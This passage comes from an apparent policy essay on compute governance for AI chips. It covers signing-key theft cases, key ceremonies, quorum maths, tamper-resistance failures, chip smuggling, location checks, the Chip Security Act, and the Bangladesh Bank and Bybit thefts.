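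Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But it still replaced the keys for its consumer accounts by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them after a manual replacement was linked to a major cloud outage. It had no automatic alert for aging keys, and the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

The key should have opened only consumer accounts, but Microsoft had begun publishing its consumer and business keys in one shared list without properly updating the software that was supposed to tell them apart. As a result, a token signed with the consumer key also opened business and government mailboxes, and the group could enter almost any account worldwide on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. It used this access on only 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and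 the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department noticed the intrusion in mid-June, a month after the first known access. It had written its own alert for unusual mailbox activity, using logs that Microsoft supplied only to customers on a premium plan. Microsoft revoked the key later that month. Revoking it also made the group easier to track, because genuine systems no longer used the key and any new signature made with it had to come from the group.

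The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The stolen key would have been useless if Microsoft had replaced its keys regularly, or if someone had been alerted to old keys and acted. Properly separating consumer and business keys would have kept the group out of government mailboxes. Other large cloud companies already had controls that could have blocked or detected the attack.

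Nobody has established how or when the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider copied the key when it was created and that a quantum computer broke the cryptography. In September 2023 it said the key had probably ended up in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails, and that staff had moved the file to a less protected network. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of any crash dump containing the key. It told the Board in November and corrected its public statement in March 2024. The group had also broken into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, through the computer of an engineer at a newly acquired company, but no direct evidence connects that break-in to the key.

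The case doesn't strictly prove that the cryptography held, but nothing in the review supports the quantum hypothesis, and copying a poorly protected key is a much simpler explanation. The Cyber Safety Review Board considered a theft by unknown means far more serious than an explained one, because the victim cannot tell whether the vulnerability has been fixed. Microsoft also could not rule out that the group had taken other keys.

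### Stolen and destroyed licence keys

An AI authoriser would have to guard its key against both theft and destruction. Theft would be worse than it was for DigiNotar or Microsoft, because those cases ended when other systems stopped trusting the key or the certificates. In Petrie's main design, not even the authoriser can change the public key in a chip's circuits, so a stolen key would keep unlocking those chips for as long as they worked. If the authoriser retired the key, the thief would still have a copy, and only the honest owners would be left without licences.

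The theft might also go unnoticed. The State Department raised the alarm because it was the victim, but forged licences would pass directly from the thief to a chip's owner, who would have no reason to report them. One of the Cyber Safety Review Board's remedies is to record every token when it is issued and check that record whenever somebody presents one. A chip with no network connection cannot check the record, so this would not help with the smuggled chips Petrie has in mind.

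Destroying the key would take effect more slowly. The chips would keep running until their current licences ran out, perhaps for several days, and then stop for good. Anyone using them for ordinary work would have to wait for new hardware.

Building more than one public key into each chip would reduce the risk from a stolen signing key but increase the risk from a lost one. Suppose one authoriser could unlock half the security blocks on each chip and another could unlock the other half. A thief with one key could unlock only half the blocks, and the chip would still not work properly. But the loss of either key would disable every chip.

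### Modules, batches and backups

A hardware security module is the usual first defence, but DigiNotar already had one, and it signed the intruder's certificates. *Securing our future* (2025) reports that after the intrusion at Microsoft, the company moved its token-signing keys into such modules, with automatic replacement. By its November 2025 update, Microsoft had also moved about 95% of the machines that sign for its business identity system to confidential computing, which isolates a program's memory from the rest of the computer.

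DigiNotar left its keys active, and an AI authoriser would find it hard not to do the same. Each security block needs its own licences, so the million chips in Petrie's illustration would need two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. No committee could approve those one at a time, so a machine would have to hold an active key and sign around the clock. An intruder who controlled that machine could request signatures, as DigiNotar's intruder did.

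One way around this is to keep a root key offline and use it to sign short-lived working keys, which sign the day-to-day licences. A stolen working key would be usable only until it expired. But the chip would have to detect the expiry, and Petrie's block counts operations and has no clock. The chip would also have to check two signatures, one on the licence and one on the working key.

Petrie also recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft exposes only one batch. If an authoriser divided a million chips equally among a hundred keys (invented numbers), each key would control 10,000 chips. Petrie considers unauthorised use a serious concern at about that number, so a cautious authoriser would want smaller batches. The keys also need separate protection, because a hundred keys in one module behind one password would probably be stolen together.

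The Microsoft case adds a second condition, that the system checking a signature must enforce the limits on each key. Microsoft had separate keys for consumers and businesses, but its email service accepted either. A key built into the chip meets this condition, because a circuit containing only batch 12's public key cannot accept a licence signed with batch 13's key.

Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups of the signing key in different places in case it is destroyed. Each backup protects against fire, flood or sabotage at the other sites, but it also gives a thief another chance to steal the key. Whoever encrypts the backups must also keep the decryption key safe.

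Key holders also need to keep access logs for years. Microsoft could not explain the theft of its signing key partly because it lacked the necessary logs. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends keeping them for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterwards, which means at least seven years for a key built into chips with a five-year life. DigiNotar's experience suggests storing the logs on a separate system, where an intruder who controls the signing machines cannot edit them.

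### Key ceremonies and the internet's root key

A key ceremony is a scripted meeting at which staff create or use an important key in front of witnesses, who check each step against the script. The best-known public example protects the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to those translations, and the chain of signatures ends at one root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, manages that key. ICANN (2024) announced that auditors had found no exceptions in its management of the key for fourteen consecutive years.

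Witnesses can confirm that everybody followed the script, but they may not be able to tell whether the equipment has been compromised. In Anderson's account, managers and auditors also met in person to create a key, and the contractor whose laptop they borrowed left with a copy. A ceremony for AI licences would need equipment that several parties had inspected beforehand, preferably parties that distrusted one another.

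*Preparing for the Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) explains that ICANN planned to change the root key every three years. The first change slipped from 2017 to 2018 because many network operators were not ready. The pandemic then restricted key ceremonies to remote attendance, and later a move to new security modules required a new key. The second change came on 11 October 2026, eight years after the first.

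IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* describes a gradual changeover. The old key signs an announcement of the new one, and systems that update automatically begin to trust the new key after observing it for 30 days. This wait gives the real owner time to react if a thief uses a stolen key to announce a successor. ICANN published the new key 21 months before the switch. By July 2026, more than 95% of the systems that reported their status had adopted it, and ICANN warned that those without it would no longer be able to look up any names.

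Branscombe (2026), in *Key change*, predicted that most people would notice nothing, except perhaps where AI-written code had set up its own DNS configuration. The prediction seems to have been about right. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, the switch to the new key went ahead on schedule, and ICANN was assessing reports that it had affected some systems. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

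Both ICANN and Microsoft put off replacing a key because they feared an outage. ICANN used the delay to prepare, while Microsoft left an old key in service and did not monitor its age. An AI authoriser would face the same pressure to delay, because a botched key replacement could stop every chip covered by a dead-man's switch. If the chips could not accept a new key, the authoriser would avoid that risk but would have to protect the original key for the life of the hardware.

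### Quorums and shared flaws

An authoriser could set up a quorum in several ways. In the simplest version, a set number of people must insert their cards before a single security module will sign. The module still contains the whole key, so a flaw in the module defeats the quorum. Alternatively, each holder can have a separate key, and the chip can check for three signatures instead of one. A third approach, threshold cryptography, divides one key into shares, and the holders compute an ordinary signature together without assembling the key. The chip then needs no extra circuitry.

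An example with invented numbers shows how much a quorum can help. Suppose there are five holders, any three of whom can sign. Over a year, each has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. A thief needs at least three of them, and the chance of that is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.05)^k(0.95)^{5-k} \approx 0.00113 + 0.00003 = 0.00116,$$

or about 0.12%. A single holder with the same weakness would give a thief a 5% chance.

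The quorum also reduces signing failures caused by absence. If each holder is independently unavailable 10% of the time, signing fails only when three or more are unavailable at once, about 0.9% of the time, compared with 10% for a single holder.

Now add a 1% chance of a shared flaw that compromises all five holders together. The risk of theft becomes

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.00116 \approx 0.011,$$

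or about 1.1%. Nine-tenths of that comes from the shared flaw. The table gives the results for other rules under the same invented assumptions.

| Signatures needed | Theft, independent risks only | Theft, with the shared flaw | Signing fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 6.0% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 41% |

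Requiring a fourth or fifth signature makes the control much less reliable and hardly any safer, because no rule can bring the risk below the 1% from the shared flaw. Better security for individual holders also helps little. Halving each holder's own risk, from 5% to 2.5%, lowers the total risk under the three-of-five rule only from 1.11% to 1.01%, whereas halving the chance of the shared flaw instead lowers it to 0.62%.

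The 1% is made up, and nobody has the data to measure the real figure for an AI authoriser. But shared flaws are common enough to worry about. DigiNotar ran its certificate authorities on eight separate servers, and the intruder took control of all eight. Five key holders could share a model of security module, a software supplier, a building or an employer. They could also share a misleading display, as the signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit did in 2025.

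Absences can also have a common cause, as when the pandemic kept people away from ICANN's ceremonies at the same time. In the invented example, a 1% chance of an event that keeps all five holders away would double the rate of failed signing, from about 0.9% to 1.8%.

An authoriser would therefore get more from a quorum by choosing dissimilar holders than by adding more of them. Five organisations in different countries, with different equipment and separately written software, would have fewer flaws in common. They would also be slower and more expensive to run, and they might disagree about whether to sign. There would be too many licences for them to approve each one, so they could realistically approve only the working keys or the rules for issuing licences. The machine that signed the licences would still need its own protection.

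### A public log of licences

In the years after DigiNotar, engineers at Google developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that makes false certificates visible. It works like this:

1. A certificate authority sends each new certificate to one or more logs.
2. The log returns a signed promise to publish the certificate within a set time.
3. The website presents that promise along with the certificate. Chrome has required such promises for new certificates since 2018 and rejects certificates without them.
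4. Website owners, or companies working for them, search the logs for certificates in their names that they never requested.

The log is append-only, so its operator can add entries but cannot secretly change or delete old ones. The log combines the hashes of all its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash remains, which the operator signs. Changing an old entry would change that hash. To prove that a log of a million certificates includes a particular one, the operator needs only about 20 hashes.

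This system doesn't stop an authority from signing a false certificate, and browsers will accept a properly logged one until somebody notices and acts. But it makes a long secret attack much harder. If it had existed in 2011, the intruder would have had to publish the Google certificate before a browser that enforced logging would accept it. Google could have found the certificate soon after 10 July, weeks before the mass attack began. The logs have since helped to expose other problems, including certificate authorities that knowingly broke the rules.

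A log of AI licences could work in a similar way, but only if the chips refused any licence that lacked the log's signed promise to record it. Otherwise a thief could use forged licences without submitting them to the log. Each security block would have to check the log's signature as well as the authoriser's, so the log's signing key would also need protecting, and an outage at the log could stop the chips. With two billion licences a day, it would also make sense to record one entry for each chip or cluster instead of one for each licence.

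The authoriser could then compare the log with its own records, and any licence it didn't recognise would suggest a stolen key or an intruder. Outsiders could count the licences, see how much computation each one allowed, and check whether a group of chips had received more than a treaty permitted. Members of an international agreement would have reason to check the log, much as website owners search for false certificates in their names.

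The log could not show what a chip computed or whether the applicant had told the truth. If the authoriser issued a licence to a front company, the entry would match the authoriser's records. The log would also omit chips whose owners had disabled the security blocks and computation on older chips that needed no licence. It might also reveal a misused licence too late, since the chip could finish the work before anybody read the entry.

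Certificates are meant to be public, but licences would contain commercial and military secrets, such as how much computing power a company or country was using and when. An authoriser could publish only hashes of the licences and show the details to approved inspectors. The public could then verify that nobody had altered the log, but would have to rely on the inspectors to notice a licence that should never have been issued.

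## Can hardware in an adversary's hands still enforce the rules?

A bank keeps its hardware security module in its own building and loses money if somebody tampers with it. An AI chip that needs a licence to run would usually sit in a data centre owned by the company or country that the licence restrains. The owner controls the guards and cameras there and can open the machine, take as long as necessary and buy more chips to practise on. The intruders at DigiNotar and Microsoft, by contrast, had to reach their targets over a network.

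Tamper resistance is a device's ability to protect its secrets and keep following its rules while someone physically attacks it. O'Gara and colleagues list it among the open problems for AI chip controls and say it may have to withstand attacks by states. Tamper resistance has a poor record so far, though most of the evidence comes from devices that had to protect a secret.

### Pay-television cards

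Satellite television was an early mass-market test of whether hardware could enforce rules against the person holding it. Broadcasters sent the same scrambled signal to every home and gave each subscriber a smartcard holding the secrets needed to unscramble it, so the card was in the hands of the person who had most to gain from defeating it. Pirates extracted the secrets from successive generations of cards and sold working copies. Broadcasters also transmitted orders to switch off channels a subscriber had stopped paying for, but some subscribers found simple ways to keep their cards from recording those orders.

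Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn described such failures in "Tamper Resistance: A Cautionary Note" (1996). They concluded that attackers routinely broke smartcards and that even a chip a government signals agency had called "the most secure processor generally available" was vulnerable.

Pay television survived all this because a pirate viewer cost the broadcaster a subscription at most, and the broadcaster could send everyone a new card every few years. An AI accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars, and nobody can recall one from an owner who wants to keep it.

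### Three attacks on trusted hardware in 2025

Many server processors now offer a trusted execution environment, a protected area that hides a program's code and data from everyone else on the machine, including its administrator. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed report identifying the software running there. It signs with a key that the manufacturer certifies and that should never leave the chip. Cloud customers use these features to check that their provider cannot read their data. A regulator could use them to check that a data centre is running approved metering software.

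In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on these environments. A team from KU Leuven, the University of Birmingham and other institutions published Battering RAM. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap and then, with the company Synkhronix, TEE.fail. The attacker needed physical access to the server and control of its ordinary software, both of which a data centre's owner already has. In the table, SGX and TDX are Intel's trusted execution environments, SEV-SNP is AMD's, and DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

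| Attack | Equipment cost | Hardware affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Read and altered protected data on Intel machines; defeated attestation on AMD machines |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Extracted the attestation key from a machine still in good standing |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Extracted Intel attestation keys; made AI work appear to have Nvidia's confidential-computing protection when it had none |

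In the Nvidia case, the stolen keys came from the server's main processor, not the AI chip. The theft is still a problem for a regulator, because the report it receives covers the whole machine.

Intel and AMD replied that these products are not meant to resist physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix. Nvidia pointed to physical controls as a way to reduce the risk. This is a fair answer for an ordinary cloud customer. A large cloud company has a reputation to protect and little reason to attack its own servers, so its physical security also protects the customer. Microsoft's move of its token-signing systems to confidential computing is similarly sound, since Microsoft guards the machines itself. But a regulator would be relying on the physical security of the party it distrusts, and the vendors have excluded the attack it most needs to worry about.

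The cryptographic news of 2026 has added a second problem for Intel's SGX, whose attestations use ECDSA on P-256, the curve now under suspicion. AMD's attestations use P-384, which is not among the curves the NSA told organisations to look for. But changing the curve would not have stopped any of the three attacks, because none of them broke the signature algorithm.

### What a forged attestation would do to a regulator

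Suppose a regulator lets a company run 10,000 chips on condition that approved software meters their work. Every hour, each server sends a signed statement that the software is running and the total work is below the limit. If the company has extracted the attestation keys, it can sign the same statements while running whatever it likes. A nonce doesn't help, because the company can use the keys to sign a response to each new one.

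The regulator would then be worse off than with no reports, because 10,000 valid signatures an hour give it a reason to send inspectors somewhere else. If it received no reports, it would at least know that it was ignorant and might send inspectors.

Revocation would help only after the regulator learned which keys had leaked, and it couldn't learn this from the signatures, because a stolen key produces the same ones as before. If the regulator learned instead that owners could extract keys from any processor of a certain model, it would have to doubt every report from that model, including the honest ones. Fox-IT had the same difficulty with DigiNotar's certificates. Browsers could stop trusting DigiNotar within days, but a regulator that stopped trusting a common server processor might have no replacement for it.

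A regulator can contain some of the damage. If every machine has its own key and the regulator has registered which machine each key belongs to, one stolen key cannot plausibly account for the work of a whole cluster. The regulator could also compare the reports with electricity use, or open a few machines at random. These checks make forgery harder and matter most when the cheating is large, but they require the inspectors whom attestation was supposed to replace.

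### A chip with no secret to steal

Petrie's embedded off-switch avoids this problem for licences, because the chip holds only public keys and thousands of blocks each make their own check.

This is a good answer to the 2025 attacks, which mostly succeeded by getting at data the hardware should have hidden. The off-switch, by contrast, must stop the owner from changing its public key or bypassing the check, but it doesn't need to keep that key secret. Physical attacks on a circuit's behaviour differ from attacks on its secrets, and success against one is little evidence of success against the other.

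The protection provided by thousands of blocks depends on whether an attacker has to defeat each one separately. If each block took an hour (an invented figure), 10,000 blocks would take about 14 months of continuous work, and the attacker would have to start again on the next chip. But the blocks are copies of a few designs, and if a design flaw let someone defeat all the copies together, the number of blocks would hardly matter. Petrie's advice to mix several kinds of block would help here, just as dissimilar holders help a quorum.

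*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares the design with two alternatives. One puts a single "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. An enclosure is easier to harden than blocks exposed across the chip's surface, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much the monitoring would slow the chip. The other reuses counters already in chips such as Nvidia's H100. It is the cheapest and, in Ansari's view, the weakest, because the counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware.

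Ansari rates on-chip metering, including Petrie's version, as still needing research and development, meaning that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. Nobody has built the off-switch into an accelerator, so independent laboratories have no chip to attack. There is also no evidence on whether such a chip would be reliable enough to sell.

Some rough arithmetic shows why reliability matters. If each of 10,000 blocks has a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one fails is

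$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%.$$

With a chance of one in 100,000 per block, the figure is about 9.5%. Manufacturers already disable faulty areas before they sell a chip, but that doesn't help with a block that fails three years later. A designer could let the chip tolerate a few dead blocks, but that would also reduce the number an attacker has to defeat. Only tests on real silicon could show how severe this tradeoff is.

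Time is also short. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide enough deployment, or five and a half to eight years total. The scheme also relies on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari expects that concentration to weaken over a similar period.

Ansari recommends making governance hardware tamper-evident, like the seals that nuclear inspectors put on equipment, so that interference leaves a trace even if nothing prevents it. This seems right for a treaty whose members admit inspectors and would suffer if caught tampering. It is much less useful for a shutdown, because an inspector would find the broken seal only after the chip had run without permission, perhaps months later, and nobody inspects smuggled chips.

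### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers have evaded the rules ever since. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate in its introduction that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. That is enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers as of early 2026.

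The estimate is uncertain. Indictments and journalism have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum, and the rest is estimated with statistical models. As Feldgoise explains, the share of the trade that is hidden makes a big difference. If half is hidden, the true total is twice what investigators have seen, and if 90% is hidden, it is ten times as much.

A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and it can be diverted at any of these sales. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was acknowledging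 to senators that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

None of these chips has a built-in off switch. The practical proposal for now is location verification, which lets the authorities detect that a chip has moved but does not shut it down.

### How well do location checks work?

CSET's October 2026 report, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, judged five categories of method by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. Inspections by mail or video, inventory software, and location by satellite or network connections all fell short on security, and some had other faults. Avellar warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the owner can stage a video inspection.

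A ping-based check relies on the delay in the chip's signed reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so for a round trip of $t$ milliseconds the distance $d$ is at most

$$d \leq \frac{200\,t}{2} = 100\,t \text{ km}.$$

A chip that replies within 4 milliseconds is no more than 400 km away. Its owner can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,500 km away, would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. Indirect routes and busy equipment add delay, so even a chip with an honest owner looks farther away than it is. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's figure for the method's accuracy, which is about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to identify the building the chip is in.

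In more than 10 million scenarios simulated by CSET, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks did. CSET still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up a suspicious result, and Feldgoise says that ping-based checks have "serious limitations".

An owner might extract the chip's key and use it elsewhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a paper by Tee and Happel for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes identifying each chip by physical quirks of its hardware instead, and reports up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Telling chips apart in a large fleet would be much harder. If one chip in 10,000 resembled a given chip closely enough to pass for it (an invented rate), a fleet of 100,000 would contain about ten such lookalikes. Small accuracy tests also don't show whether a determined owner could imitate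 a fingerprint.

CSET can reasonably call ping-based checks secure enough while Tee and Happel worry about stolen keys, because export enforcement doesn't have to catch everything. Feldgoise describes its aim as detecting and disrupting large smuggling rings. Suppose a check has only a 5% chance of exposing each diverted chip. If those chances were independent, a shipment of 100 chips would trigger at least one alarm 99.4% of the time, and one alarm can start an investigation. (They would not be fully independent, since a smuggler who can fool the check on one chip can probably fool it on others.)

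A location check good enough to catch smugglers could still be far too weak to support a shutdown, which has to stop nearly every chip. If a control stopped 95% of 450,000 smuggled chips, 22,500 would keep running, more than twice the number at which Petrie considers unauthorised use a serious concern.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version would require advanced chips to have a security mechanism before export and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text in March 2026, which Rehman (2026) quotes at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The revised text defines a mechanism broadly, as software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the buyer's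 site. The Commerce Department would choose which to require.

That freedom could produce a strong rule or a weak one. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists a company's own declaration among the options, alongside inspections and pings. A declaration would do little to stop a company that is itself smuggling. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also points out that an owner who knows when an audit is coming can move things first.

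The committee's deadlines are also long. Commerce would have a year to require basic mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original bill. Any requirement for stronger mechanisms would follow an assessment due within two years. Commerce could then take another two years to impose it, or decide not to. If the bill became law this month on those terms, stronger mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2030.

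People who disagree about whether this is feasible are often arguing about different things. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that a software-only check based on delay looked feasible and fairly cheap, at under $1 million to set up. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the Nvidia staff put nothing in writing and the company did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is plausible, partly because of what Nvidia did next.

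On 30 November Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia gave no start date. According to Voltgrid News, the tool covers 100,000 chips so far. Chips can evidently report their location when their owners cooperate. A smuggler will not install the software, but a registered chip that stops reporting would be a lead.

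Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a different objection, that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company's regional customers or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that real-time tracking at scale would need more infrastructure and international cooperation than exist. The point about context is stronger, and better pings would not answer it. A Chinese company that rents computing power in Malaysia never has to move a chip, which is why Congress is considering separate limits on remote access.

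Someone also has to investigate the alarms. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the export-control bureau's resources as extremely constrained. A system that flagged thousands of chips would give the bureau's few investigators more leads than they could pursue.

The bill is now close to passing. In July congressional leaders moved to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the measures, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach the three bills. As of 4 December Congress had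 not released the final text, so the options and deadlines in the committee's version may still change.

Even a strict version would not require an off-switch. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a page in support of the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill does not require any mechanism that might hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Foster wants to go further. He told MIT Technology Review that he will introduce a bill in the new year requiring advanced chips to have a licence to operate, which would be verified before the chip could connect. That would turn a system for locating chips into one that can stop them from running, and it would have to work on chips whose owners have a strong incentive to defeat it.

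## Can authorised signers be made to approve the wrong thing?

A chip that withstood every attack in its owner's workshop would still run on a licence that somebody had approved by mistake. A signature ties a key to an exact string of bytes, but the official who approves a licence reads a description on a screen, such as "renew batch 12 for seven days". When she presses a button, a device signs whatever the computer has sent it. If the description is wrong, the signature is still valid, even though she never saw what she was signing.

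Two very large thefts, which US authorities attribute to North Korea, show that a valid authorisation can differ from what the owner of the funds wanted. In 2016 thieves sent payment orders in the name of Bangladesh's central bank without its staff knowing. In 2025 thieves tricked key holders at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, into signing away the contents of a wallet.

### Bangladesh Bank, 2016

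The Federal Reserve Bank of New York holds dollars for about 250 central banks and other official institutions. On 4 February 2016 it received 35 orders to move roughly $951 million out of Bangladesh Bank's account, according to The Daily Star's *NY Fed responds, defends its role*. The orders came over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions.

Nobody at Bangladesh Bank had authorised the payments. A 2018 criminal complaint from the US Department of Justice alleges that hackers entered the bank's network about a year before the theft, using emails that looked like job applications. Days before the theft, they reached the system that connected the bank to SWIFT, where they could pose as employees allowed to send payments. They also interfered with the printed confirmations and the database that normally showed staff what the bank had sent.

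The New York Fed said that SWIFT had "fully authenticated" the instructions, according to Fortune's *Here’s How the Fed Defended Allegations of Stolen Bangladesh Funds* (2016). This was correct, because the messages did come from Bangladesh Bank's system, which is what the authentication established.

Bentley (2016), in *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million*, reports that the New York Fed first rejected all of the thieves' 35 payment orders because they were badly formatted. The thieves corrected them and sent them again the same day. This time the Fed paid five, worth $101 million, and held the other 30, worth $850 million.

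The Fed described its checks in a letter to Carolyn Maloney, a member of Congress, which The Daily Star quotes. Software screens each order for correct formatting and possible breaches of US sanctions, and an employee reviews any that fail. The sanctions screen flagged orders in a batch of 30, and the employees who reviewed them decided that the whole group looked suspicious. The Fed wrote that these steps, which exist to keep it from sending dollars to someone under sanctions, "are not designed to protect our customers from an unauthorised transfer".

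A bank in Sri Lanka stopped the fifth payment, for $20 million, because the thieves had misspelled the word "foundation". The remaining $81 million reached four accounts in the Philippines, opened nine months earlier under fictitious names, and most of it disappeared through casinos. A sanctions filter and the spelling mistake, not the cryptography, prevented the loss of about $870 million.

These checks worked because they examined an order's content rather than its origin, but they were inconsistent. A source close to Bangladesh Bank told Reuters that the four payments to the Philippines went to individuals, which was rare for a central bank, and that the same names appeared on some of the orders the Fed had blocked. The Fed said there was nothing wrong with its procedures.

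Bangladesh Bank then struggled to withdraw the orders. According to a document described in Gulf Times' *Fed had major lapse in robbery*, SWIFT advised the bank on Saturday 6 February to isolate its local server. Isolating the server was sensible, but it cut off the bank's authenticated route to New York. Staff rang a number on the Fed's website and reached nobody, then sent four emails and a fax. Their formal stop messages went out two days later, when the system was working again. The Fed replied on 9 February. According to The Daily Star, the thieves received the money that same day.

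Much of this history still comes from organisations defending themselves. A sealing order in New York Supreme Court's *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (2026) shows that Bangladesh Bank's suit against the Philippine bank that held the four accounts was still before the court in January 2026. In Bangladesh, investigators have now missed the deadline for their report to the court a hundred times, according to a Bengali-language article by bdnews24 (2026).

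### Bybit, 2025

Bybit kept a large store of ether, a cryptocurrency, in a multi-signature wallet, an account that releases funds only after a set number of key holders sign. Bybit required three signatures. The signers used wallet software from a supplier called Safe through a web page.

On 21 February 2025, signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's wallets. The message they signed gave thieves control of the sending wallet, and the thieves emptied it. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea and puts the loss at about $1.5 billion.

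Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, was the last to sign. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports him as saying that all the signers had seen the correct address on their screens. Thirty minutes after he approved the transfer, his chief financial officer called to tell him that all the ether was gone, according to a New York Times article reprinted by Oman Observer (2025).

The forensic evidence supports Zhou's version, though he had an obvious interest in it. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) describes an interim report by the security firm Sygnia. The attackers had compromised the computer of a developer at Safe and altered the code behind the web page. Sygnia found the altered code on every machine used to sign the transaction. The attackers put clean code back two minutes after the theft. Sygnia found no compromise of Bybit's own systems.

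The signers had another source of information, the small hardware devices that held their keys. Some devices of this kind can show part of the real message on their own screens. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, says the signers approved without verifying the full details on those screens (Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*).

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, agree that a careful review could have prevented the theft, but point out that the underlying data was not human-readable. Bybit had also made a legitimate transaction of the same unusual type in January, so a signer who noticed the type might reasonably have let it pass. Trail of Bits, in *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), goes further and calls the relevant details "nearly impossible for most users to detect". Blaming the signers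 therefore seems a little unfair. A check that depends on a chief executive correctly decoding raw data at night, during a routine job, will eventually fail.

### Bypassed operators and deceived operators

Bangladesh Bank and Bybit needed different protection because Bybit's operators supplied the signatures for the theft, while Bangladesh Bank's operators took no part. Requiring a person in Dhaka to press a button on a separate device for every SWIFT payment would have made the theft much harder for thieves working remotely. Bybit already required approval on a separate device. An accurate display would have done little for Bangladesh Bank because nobody there was looking at the orders when they went out.

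The cases also differ in what happened after authorisation. In New York, software and employees examined the orders, and another bank could still refuse the money. A blockchain has no employees to examine transactions, so the network executed the message once it had enough valid signatures.

A gated AI chip works more like the blockchain than a bank. Petrie's security block checks a signature and raises the chip's allowance, and nobody reviews whether, say, a hospital needs so much computing power. Designers like this because a circuit can't be bribed, but it also removes the human discretion that saved most of Bangladesh Bank's money, even if by luck.

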